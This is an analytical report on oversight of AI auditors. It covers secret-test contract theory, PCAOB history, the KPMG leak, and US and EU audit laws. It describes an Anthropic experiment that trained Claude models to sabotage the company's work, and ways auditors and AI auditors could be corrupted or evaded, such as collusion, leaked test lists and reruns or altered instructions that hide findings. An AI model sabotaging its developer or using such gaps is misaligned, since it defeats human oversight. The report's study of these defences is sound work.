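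Ann owns the restaurant and pays Bob to count the till every night and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays him a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he can collect it without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but he also has no reason to count.

Ann's solution is to take some money from the till herself on certain nights, without telling Bob. She then pays him only if his report agrees with what she did:

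| | Bob reports a mismatch | Bob reports no mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Ann took money | Bob gets his wage | No wage |
| Ann took nothing | No wage | Bob gets his wage |

Bob can't know which report will earn him his wage unless he counts the till. Once he has counted, telling the truth pays best.

The size of each payment depends on how often Ann takes money. Suppose a regulator wants an auditor to examine AI systems, at a cost of $100,000 each, and secretly plants a fault in 5 per cent of them. An auditor that always reports "no fault" without looking will be right 95 per cent of the time. To make looking worthwhile, the regulator has to pay at least $2 million for finding a planted fault, because 5 per cent of $2 million is $100,000. This reward has to be larger if planted faults are rarer. The regulator also has to pay at least about $105,000 for a correct clean report, or the auditor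 could do better by always reporting a fault.

In Rahman's fuller version, a principal employs a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. The principal usually tells Friday to work, but occasionally tells him in secret to shirk. The principal pays Friday if he was told to work and Robinson confirms that he did, and pays Robinson if his report matches Friday's secret instruction. The principal can have Robinson monitor only occasionally, as long as Friday's pay is high enough when he does. If Robinson monitors one day in ten, Friday's pay for a confirmed day's work has to be ten times his cost of working.

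Robinson might still find a shortcut. Rahman argues that if no test could distinguish the shortcut from proper monitoring, it must also catch a shirking worker, so it works as monitoring. If some test can distinguish them, the principal can punish Robinson for taking it. The same reasoning applies to shortcuts within the shortcut. Rahman showed that this sequence ends under reasonable conditions, such as when each person has a limited number of possible actions, so the principal doesn't need an endless line of new guards.

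Rahman acknowledged that the contract does not prevent collusion, which is a serious weakness. Friday can tell Robinson what he was secretly told to do, and then neither has to make any effort. Rahman noted that Robinson might reasonably ignore this as mere talk, and that adding another worker could make a collusion-proof version possible. But with only one worker, he found no way to prevent Robinson from buying the information.

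Applied literally, the contract would also punish an auditor for reporting a real fault. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by reporting it. In the theory, workers don't steal because the contract also gives them enough reason not to. But an AI developer's model can have faults that nobody planted, so a regulator would have to pay auditors for finding those too, after someone else had confirmed them.

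Organisations already use less formal versions of the idea. American airport security puts images of bombs on baggage inspectors' screens, and government investigators have smuggled nuclear materials across the border to test the guards. Rahman also describes police departments that dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they would hand in the full amount. These tests usually cost far less than a $2 million reward, because an employer can dismiss an inspector who fails.

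### A planted saboteur at Anthropic

AI researchers can test an auditor by training a model to misbehave and asking the auditor to find the fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic staff tested whether the company's usual pre-release audit would notice a model that was trying to sabotage Anthropic. They used a format called a blind auditing game, which they credit to Marks and colleagues (2025).

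The researchers took a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew a good deal about Anthropic's internal work and trained three copies to sabotage that work, for instance by deleting data or damaging code. One copy learned from examples of extreme sabotage, and the other two from examples meant to be subtle. One of those two also learned from invented documents that gave it a motive. The game also included two harmless models.

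An automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations and a report on the models. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five models correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model.

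The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only the extreme saboteur. The agent had also found clear evidence against the other two, but it was lost among thousands of conversations, many of which showed other odd behaviour. Bowman found that evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Labelling the five models by coin toss would get them all right one time in 32. Treutlein and colleagues did not train the saboteurs to hide from an audit, and all three misbehaved openly some of the time. They also sometimes sabotaged coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic, which made them easier to find. But the harmless models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic sells, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

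The game tested Bowman's skill, not his honesty. He knew he was playing it and had no reason to protect a saboteur. An auditor willing to hide a real problem for money could do just as well and use the score to win the next contract. To test honesty, someone would have to plant a model in what seemed to be a real audit and give the auditor a reason to keep quiet about it. Police departments have set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer protection for a fee. A regulator could similarly have a manager hint at a longer contract in return for a milder report.

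That would be hard to arrange in such a small field. An auditor who has spent months inside a company may notice an unfamiliar model, and an actor could hardly pass for a manager the auditor has met. The developer is best placed to train the planted model because it has the original. But if it wants a lenient audit, it can tell the auditor which model is planted, as Friday could tell Robinson about his instruction. A regulator or a different evaluator would therefore have to make the planted model and keep it secret from the developer's staff who deal with the auditor.

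### The American accounting board

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is probably the best-documented example of a second guard. Congress created it in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the firms that audit publicly traded companies. It registers these firms, sets standards for their work, inspects a selection of their audits and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the board.

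The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. By law it must publish a report on each inspection of a firm that audits public companies. The most widely used result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. This means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the company's accounts may still have been correct.

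Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four audit firms had a combined deficiency rate of 8 per cent in 2025. The average across all inspected firms was 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025). The rate was higher for audits of brokerage firms. Inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of those they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

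The board picks most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate the share of all audits that are deficient. Even so, they show that auditors often signed opinions without enough evidence to support them, more than 20 years after Congress created the board to prevent this.

BF Borgers, a small Colorado accounting firm with hundreds of clients, was an extreme case. In May 2024 the SEC accused it of fraud affecting more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, the firm's staff copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and presented them as new work. Some papers recorded planning meetings that had never taken place. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and to stop auditing public companies permanently. By then, investors had received several years of worthless audits, even though the firm was already subject to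 two layers of oversight.

### The stolen inspection lists

An inspection is a surprise test only if the audit firm doesn't know which audits the inspectors will review. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained the board's confidential lists of audits to be inspected. KPMG had been doing badly in inspections, and in 2015 it hired Brian Sweet from the board's staff. He brought confidential documents with him. Jeffrey Wada, who still worked for the board and hoped for a job at KPMG, supplied later lists.

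KPMG staff used the 2016 list to go back over the files of audits they had already signed, so the files would look better to inspectors. The firm could improve its score this way without improving its audits. The scheme ended in early 2017, after someone inside KPMG (an "intervenor" in Hurwicz's terms) reported it and the firm informed the regulators.

KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's charges, which also covered cheating by its staff on training exams. The same year, a jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York ruled, in an unrelated case, that a government agency's confidential plans for regulation were not property under the fraud laws. The courts later vacated the convictions of Wada and Middendorf.

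The hope of a job was enough to corrupt Wada, the second guard in this case, and AI evaluators face the same temptation. The case also suggests that anyone who sets up secret tests for AI auditors should ask for a law that specifically forbids leaking them, since prosecutors may not be able to rely on general fraud laws.

### The board in 2026

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board as part of a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the proposal. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Its new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, took office in February 2026 and wants to rethink how the board inspects firms. He told the board's staff to draft a request for comments on a delayed quality-control standard. According to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026), the request was likely to seek views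 on which of the standard's requirements are unnecessary.

The SEC (2026) also cut the board's budget for the year by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million. Most of the money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies. This is a working example of pooled funding, and it stops any one company from cutting off the board's income. But the SEC approves the fee and the budget each year, so the board still depends on whoever controls the SEC.

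Enforcement actions against auditors have also become rarer. The board and the SEC together brought 39 in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, according to The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025* (2026). The board brought most of its 2025 actions before its previous chair, Erica Williams, resigned in July.

These changes make the board's good news harder to interpret. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) notes that the board's staff reported in October that audit quality had kept improving across a broad range of firms. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, casts doubt on whether four firms could improve so much at once. If the trend since 2022 had continued,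 their combined deficiency rate would have been about 17 per cent, or 14 per cent based on a shorter trend. The article puts the odds of so large a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000.

That calculation rules out luck in the choice of audits, but the lower rate could still reflect either better auditing or more lenient inspection. The article suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings, though it describes this as speculation about a confidential process. Audit firms have 30 days to challenge a draft report and can then ask the SEC for a review. The board dated all four reports the same day in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ran from 21 May to 22 July, with EY's last. The article's trend also starts in a bad year. The Big Four's rate was 12 per cent in 2020, so a low rate has a precedent, but a fall from 20 to 8 per cent in one year still needs an explanation.

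Readers can't settle the question, because the law keeps the drafts and the firms' objections secret. The public sees the final score but not how it was reached, so publicity is only a partial check. The article suggests that companies' audit committees ask their auditors what changed between the draft and the final report, which the rules allow the auditors to reveal. Congress could also investigate.

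The people above a board can weaken it in this way without bribing anyone. They can choose its members and set its budget, and they may sincerely believe that it was too strict. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, described his agency's oversight as a check on the board's considerable power over audit firms and on the risk of excessive burdens. That is a reasonable job for a third guard, but it does not protect investors from a board that is too lenient. The president and Congress are above the SEC, and the voters are above them, but few voters have heard of the board.

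### An oversight board for AI auditors

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) drew on audits in finance, health and environmental protection to propose a similar body for AI, an audit oversight board. It would accredit AI auditors, hold them to common standards and help qualified outsiders get access to the systems they need to examine. The paper also proposed a national incident reporting system to help auditors decide where to look.

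An auditor accredited by such a board would have more to lose from a false report, and a developer would find it harder to turn away an accredited auditor it disliked. The board could also check a much larger share of the auditors' work than the PCAOB does, because there are only a few frontier developers.

Because the field is small, the board would also have to recruit from the same few dozen organisations that it oversaw, and its staff might hope to return to them or to join a developer. A case like Wada's could therefore arise at the board within a year or two. Long fixed terms and a budget set by formula would protect the board from some of the pressure that the PCAOB has faced. So would publishing every finding that the board removed from a draft and the reason for removing it, with any dangerous details redacted.

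### Checking the paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, raised a more basic objection to this kind of arrangement in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that as audits multiply, auditors examine less of the activity itself and more of the systems meant to control it. Organisations respond by producing the records that auditors want to see. Each new layer of auditing then checks the records of the layer below, so the audits can reassure people even when nobody has examined the activity itself.

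Much in the accounting board's history supports him. Its inspectors have to rely mostly on an auditor's files to judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, so KPMG's staff could prepare for an inspection by improving the files. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) also cautions that the findings show how firms comply with standards and requirements, and are not a comprehensive assessment of a firm. An AI oversight board could easily come to rely on files in the same way. It might confirm that an auditor had a conflict-of-interest policy and a signed test plan without ever learning whether the model was dangerous.

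Paperwork still has value because a signed record gives a later investigator something to compare with the facts. The copied files at BF Borgers recorded work that nobody had done, which helped to prove the fraud.

The best answer to Power's objection is for the second guard to repeat some of the first guard's work. In the Gujarat back-checks, the engineering colleges measured the pollution again instead of reading the auditors' files. An AI oversight board could rerun a random selection of an auditor's tests on saved copies of the same models, and occasionally plant a faulty model to see whether the auditor reports it. An auditor's opinions about a company's management would be much harder to check this way, so Power's objection remains strongest there.

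Repeating a random sample of tests is much more likely to catch an auditor who cheats often than one who cheats once. Suppose an auditor runs 100 tests and the board repeats 20 of them. If the auditor falsified ten results, the board has about a 90 per cent chance of repeating at least one of those tests. If the auditor falsified only the result that would have stopped a release, the chance is 20 per cent. The board should therefore always repeat the tests on which a release depends, and choose the others at random.

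## Laws that license or require AI auditors

A government that licenses auditors can stop a careless one from working without having to prove fraud. In 2026 California and Connecticut passed laws to approve AI auditors, and Illinois passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to hire one every year. None of the three states does both. The audits Illinois requires will be done by unlicensed firms, and California won't require developers to hire the auditors it approves.

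### The case for licensed verifiers

An *independent verification organization* (IVO) is a private body that a government licenses to check AI developers against set standards. Scholl traces a similar idea to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Hadfield calls it "regulatory markets". Governments would set safety outcomes, license private regulators to pursue them, and require developers to pay one of these regulators for oversight.

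The policy writer Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version. *Liability for misuse of models* explains that under his proposal, a developer that met the standards of a licensed private body could not be sued for harm that customers caused by misusing its models. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes companies opting in to earn a trusted signal and more legal certainty.

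Supporters argue that governments struggle to write good rules for AI because legislators know less about the systems than the companies that build them, and a fixed rule can't keep up with the technology. For example, a law might name a particular test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If developers learn to train for that test, it becomes useless, but the legislature may take years to replace it. Under the IVO model, the law would state only that models must not give such help, and the verifiers could change their tests every month. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* reports that Fathom's representative, Mansbach, similarly said traditional regulation can't close the gaps in speed and technical capacity.

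A government can withdraw the licence of any verifier that fails to secure the required outcomes, which is supposed to keep the verifiers honest. Competition is supposed to make them improve their methods.

Fathom also presents the builder, the tester and the standard-setter as three separate entities, but according to a handout published by the Minnesota House of Representatives, licensed IVOs develop the technical criteria that companies must meet. Even if the government sets the goal, the tester decides much of what counts as reaching it. An IVO could therefore apply its criteria honestly and still attract clients by choosing easier ones.

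### California's designation and register

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors in September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the text and earlier drafts of the first, which moved far from Fathom's model. In the original draft, the state attorney general would have approved private bodies for three years at a time, and a certificate from one of them would have been a defence against lawsuits over injury or damage. A later draft reduced this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The final law includes neither the defence nor the presumption, and allows a court to consider an audit without treating it as conclusive.

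The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate IVOs and when it will suspend or remove them. It must consider misleading applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO can accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but not on what it found at any company.

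The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know which tests are practical, but they work for companies that would prefer easy ones, so the balance of members in these groups may matter as much as the criteria in the law.

The second law, whose text appears in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), sets up a public register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer or carry out a "covered" AI audit in California without registering. Several of its independence rules address threats listed in the accountants' code of ethics. A registered auditor can't judge a system that it materially designed or operated for the same client. It can't assign someone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months, and its staff can't negotiate for a job there while they are working on the audit.

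An earlier draft also banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit, but lawmakers removed that rule. An auditor can therefore start discussing a job with the company within days of signing a report, so most of the temptation to favor a possible future employer remains.

The audit report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This is useful, but the report goes to the audited company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it, so the readers who most need to know about those gaps may never learn of them.

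An auditor can lose its registration for a false report, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general. The auditor first gets a chance to contest the removal or correct the problem. The agency may investigate when it receives a report of misconduct, but it has no duty to inspect auditors' work. A company is unlikely to complain about a clean report it didn't deserve, so the best source of complaints is probably the auditor's own staff, whom the law protects from retaliation. Licensed accountants are exempt from many of the rules on independence and reports if they follow their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board handles complaints against them.

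The law may also not cover much of what AI evaluators do. It covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows its published safety framework would probably count, but a test of whether its model can break into a network might not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) noted in July that California had not yet enacted any requirement for independent AI audits, so the register will at first govern a service that companies choose to buy.

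Registration could be expensive. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) gives the agency's estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. That would burden a small nonprofit but not a large accounting firm. But many more than 50 auditors might share the cost, because the register covers many kinds of AI besides frontier models.

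Newsom also appointed a group of experts to report on the most powerful AI systems by November 2026. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they will recommend whether California should require embedded evaluators at the companies developing these systems and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit. Requiring companies to admit evaluators would fill the largest gap in the two laws.

### Annual audits in Illinois

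Illinois starts with developers, requiring them to be audited. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the state's law the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the profession needed to carry out the audit does not exist.

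The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of large AI developers from 1 January 2028. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps to build a biological weapon. The auditor checks whether the developer has done both, whether it has published the required reports on new models, and whether its statements about risk are misleading.

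A developer could pass the audit by writing an undemanding framework and following it, because the audit does not assess whether a model is safe enough to release. But it does check whether the developer keeps its own safety commitments, which OpenAI's November agreements with its four assessors leave out.

The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read this material on site and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions could slow an audit considerably, but a legal right of access puts the auditor in a stronger position than a contract the developer can refuse to renew.

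Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The report must identify the people who did the audit and any conflicts of interest they have, describe the information they examined, and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer makes the redactions and has to explain them as far as it safely can. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too. METR can publicly dispute redactions at Anthropic, but the Act doesn't give auditors a right to do so.

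The Act is strictest about payment and ownership. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns millions from promoting a developer's products could also audit that developer. The Act also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, or stop auditors from going to work for the developer afterwards.

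Only developers face fines under the Act, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. An auditor that files a false report might face a lawsuit or a penalty under other laws, but it has no Illinois licence to lose. The fines are also small for these developers. In the earlier example of a failed safety test, reporting the failure would have cost the developer $50 million in delay. Even if Illinois were certain to discover that the framework had been broken and to impose the maximum first fine, hiding the failure would still save the developer $49 million. The developer could also lose customers who read about the breach, so publication probably deters more than the fine.

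### Connecticut's pilot

Connecticut's new online safety law sets up a pilot of IVOs that begins on 1 July 2027, according to BABL AI, an audit firm. The state's Department of Consumer Protection will run it and can approve up to five organisations. The pilot is meant to test whether third parties can help ensure compliance with the state's laws on AI and data privacy, according to a bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A policy institute will then evaluate the pilot and make recommendations.

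A certificate would help a company in court without fully protecting it from liability. This gives developers a reason to take part, but also a reason to seek out the approved organisation that is easiest to satisfy. A good evaluation would therefore compare the five organisations' decisions on the same system. If one passed a system that the other four failed, its standards may be too low, which a count of certificates issued would not show.

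### European audits and evaluations

For several years, the European Union has required audits of some technology companies. Under Article 37 of its Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check how each company handles duties such as assessing the risks from its recommendation algorithms, which makes this the closest working precedent for Illinois.

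The platform chooses the auditor but must give it access to relevant data and premises. The auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to for the next 12. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. If it couldn't examine something, it must explain why in its report.

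A platform that doesn't get a fully positive opinion has a month to explain what it will do about the auditor's recommendations. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It can remove confidential material from the public version, but the European Commission receives the full version. The Commission can therefore judge whether the redactions hide anything important, which Illinois officials are not guaranteed the chance to do.

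Large accounting and consulting firms did many of the audits. In the first round of reports, published in 2024, EY audited Google and Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. Similar firms may do much of the auditing in Illinois. They know how to examine a company's controls and have the staff to begin quickly, but they would need to hire or borrow people who understand how a frontier model can deceive its testers.

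The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to have independent outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. They can skip this testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they search early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic in such a small field, but it gives developers a reason to search half-heartedly. The evaluators' reports go to the European AI Office, while the public may get only a summary of the developer's own report.

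### The rules compared

| Rules | Who must be audited | Who picks and pays the auditor | Who licenses and can strike off the auditor | What must be published | What follows a false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Nobody | Company being assessed may pick and pay | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs and can remove them | Designation criteria, but no audit findings | Possible suspension or loss of designation |
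| California, AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | Company being audited may pick and pay | Government Operations Agency keeps the register and can remove auditors | Register entries, but not audit reports | Possible removal and referral to the attorney general |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Developer picks and may pay | Nobody | Summary and redacted audit report | No penalty for the auditor in the Act |
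| Connecticut pilot | Nobody named in the official summary | Typically the developer | Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five IVOs | Not specified in the official summary | No penalty named in the official summary |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines, yearly | Platform picks and pays | Nobody under Article 37 | Audit report and the platform's response, without confidential material | No penalty for the auditor in Article 37 |
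| EU code of practice | Signatories' models with systemic risk, with exceptions | Developer picks and usually pays | Nobody under the code | Summary of the developer's report where needed | No penalty for the evaluator in the code |

The audited company can pick its auditor under every set of rules in the table. None of the compulsory audits requires a licensed auditor.

### Bills in Congress

A federal law could combine compulsory audits with licensed auditors. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *The Inspector*, on the blog thesythesis.ai, frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire IVOs to audit them twice a year. *The Auditor*, on the same blog, adds that developers could face fines of $1 million a day and that the programme would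 receive $100 million a year. A daily fine of that size would pass the $50 million in the earlier example after 50 days, so it would be a far stronger threat than the one in Illinois.

The FRONTIER Act replaced the draft when its sponsors introduced it in the House in July. It would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Reporting to the government as well as the client would make it harder for the client to suppress an unwelcome report. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) supports the bill by comparing AI developers to aircraft makers and drug companies, which don't get to decide on their own whether their products are safe.

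The bill was still waiting for a committee vote in early October, though Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, had called for one in September. If it passes, it could also change the audits in Illinois. Developers there can follow a federal law instead of the state's rules if the federal law's audit requirements are at least substantially equivalent and the state's emergency management agency accepts it as a substitute.

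Supporters of independent verification describe different kinds of checks. In Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom calls it a "crash test of the products themselves" rather than an audit of whether a company kept its word. But according to AI Frontiers, the FRONTIER Act has IVOs audit developers' efforts to manage risk. The difference matters because a second team could repeat a product test much more easily than an audit of risk management.

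### Verifiers that depend on their clients

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues against letting developers choose their auditors in his AI Frontiers essay. He expects competition among independent verification organisations (IVOs), which is supposed to improve them, to favour lenient ones instead, as it did among credit-rating agencies before 2008. In his view, protection from lawsuits makes this worse, because a developer that would otherwise have a reason to reduce risk by any affordable means only has to meet the conditions for protection.

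Weil's first objection still applies to California's final law, but his second does not, because designation gives developers no legal protection. In July, Weil wrote about SB 813 as a failed bill, and the version he criticised did fail.

Proponents reply that a government can revoke the licence of an IVO that is too lenient. This threat may deter leniency less when an IVO depends heavily on one client. Suppose an IVO earns the same amount from each of five developers, and an unfavourable report gives it a 50 per cent chance of losing the client concerned. An honest unfavourable report then costs it an expected 10 per cent of its income. Losing the licence would cost it everything, so leniency stops paying once the chance of revocation exceeds 10 per cent. If the IVO has only one client, the expected cost of honesty rises to 50 per cent of its income, and the chance of revocation would have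 to exceed 50 per cent. A licensing law should therefore limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one developer.

Weil also argues that to notice when an IVO is too lenient, a government needs people who can challenge the IVO's technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies. If it could reliably find such people, it would have less reason to hand the work to private firms. This is a good objection to a licensing office that only reads applications, but it is weaker against one that commissions repeat tests, as in Gujarat, because checking a sample takes fewer experts than doing every audit.

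Scholl is more pessimistic about the market. He expects IVOs to apply the least demanding rules the government allows and compete on speed and cost, because anything else would be bad business. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, had argued that independent verification could "insulate the facts" from political choices. Scholl replies that vaccines are safe, but the facts have not kept them out of politics.

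He compares buyers of AI with buyers of buildings, who usually want a strict fire code because a fire could destroy their property. Someone buying an AI system may be glad if its developer spent less on testing and more on features, since much of the danger falls on other people. This seems right for catastrophic risks but less convincing for ordinary faults, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, because the customer would bear the loss.

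Scholl also points out that an IVO's only serious sanction in Fathom's version is to refuse certification and risk losing its own income. In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer and still keep it as a client. Legislators could correct this weakness by adding a fine that goes to the state, which would let the IVO respond to a moderate fault without ending the relationship or profiting from the accusation.

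### Insurance instead of a licence

Proponents often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American company whose safety mark appears on electrical goods. Manufacturers pay it to test their products, yet people trust the mark. Weil uses the same example against them. UL began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests because they paid when buildings burned down. He argues that manufacturer-paid testing still works today because an unsafe toaster would usually hurt the people who bought it, so manufacturers have to convince buyers that it is safe.

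His alternative, compulsory liability insurance, would replace the verifier with insurers. An insurer would lose money on claims if it charged a dangerous developer too little, and lose the customer if it charged too much. It could hire the same specialists as an IVO or pay an independent evaluator, whose client would then want an accurate answer. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, but would not have to judge which models are safe.

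Weil would have insurance policies cover a developer's whole operation, usually for a year at a time. A large new training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger a new assessment. He expects insurers to charge more when they can't see what a developer is doing, which would give the developer a financial reason to open its records.

The insurance market may not be ready for this. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of policies that exclude AI risks, and recommends a government database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are. Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* finds that insurers lack sophisticated models of the risks from frontier AI. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before there was any record of satellite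 losses, and that they can price cautiously when they have little evidence. But cautious prices do not show which developers are safer unless insurers can tell safer developers from riskier ones.

Weil accepts that no private insurer could cover the largest disasters. He would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight in place. He also suggests that all frontier developers share the cost if one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators do after an accident at any reactor. Each developer would then have a reason to care how its rivals are audited.

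CSIS also recommends licensing IVOs, so the two designs can be combined. An insurer could use a licensed verifier's report to set its premiums.

### Provisions that would reduce the conflict

California, Illinois and the EU all forbid audit fees that depend on the result. This stops a developer from paying extra for a pass, but an auditor may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year. The EU's Digital Services Act also restricts related consulting and limits an auditor's appointment to ten years. That is a long time in AI, however, and a platform can still replace a strict auditor after one year.

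Publication answers the objection better, because rival auditors and journalists can then look for mistakes. A framework that Anthropic released in June 2026 goes further than Illinois on publication. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an evaluator would publish its own review of the developer's risk report, including whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it disagreed with the main conclusions. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise criticise the developer freely, including for its conduct during the review.

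A legal duty can also make audits worse if companies treat it as a formality. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's register law, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent tests that are only for show. Both could be right, depending on what the law requires. A duty to open specified records and answer the auditor's questions is harder to satisfy with paperwork than a duty to obtain a signed report once a year.

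The most direct remedy would be to assign auditors, as in Gujarat. Illinois could have a public body choose a firm from an approved list to do each developer's annual audit. Having a second approved firm repeat the tests would also give the state evidence for withdrawing a firm's approval.

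## AI systems as auditors

AI systems already do much of the reading in AI audits because a developer's records are far too long for people to get through. Six auditors splitting 100,000 records of what a model did, and spending five minutes on each, would need about 174 eight-hour working days. That is roughly eight months, twice as long as Apollo's whole engagement at OpenAI. METR's reviewers of the Hugging Face incident gave much of their reading to AI agents for this reason.

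Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, gives another reason. A person can look for a planted fault only once, because afterwards they know the answer, and there are too few experts to repeat the test with new people. A program can restart from the same state hundreds of times, so researchers can measure how often it succeeds. Restarting would also make Rahman's secret tests cheaper, since a program with no memory of earlier tests can't learn to expect them.

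### What independence means for a program

Conflict-of-interest rules written for people cover things like owning shares in the developer or hoping to work there, so they miss most of what could bias an AI auditor. Its risk of bias depends more on who built it, who runs it, how closely it is related to the audited model, and who can change its instructions.

The developer of an AI auditor influences, through training, which faults it treats as serious. Whoever runs the auditor chooses which records it reads, and can run it several times and keep the mildest report. A rerun costs far less than another human inspection and can be hidden from outsiders.

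Changing the instructions may be the easiest way to corrupt an AI auditor. One sentence telling it to ignore failures in unfinished features could remove a class of findings from every report. Somebody on a human team given the same instruction might object or tell a regulator. An auditor could guard against this by giving the regulator a sealed copy of its instructions and the name of the model version before the audit starts, so that a later change would leave evidence.

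### Judges that score their own answers

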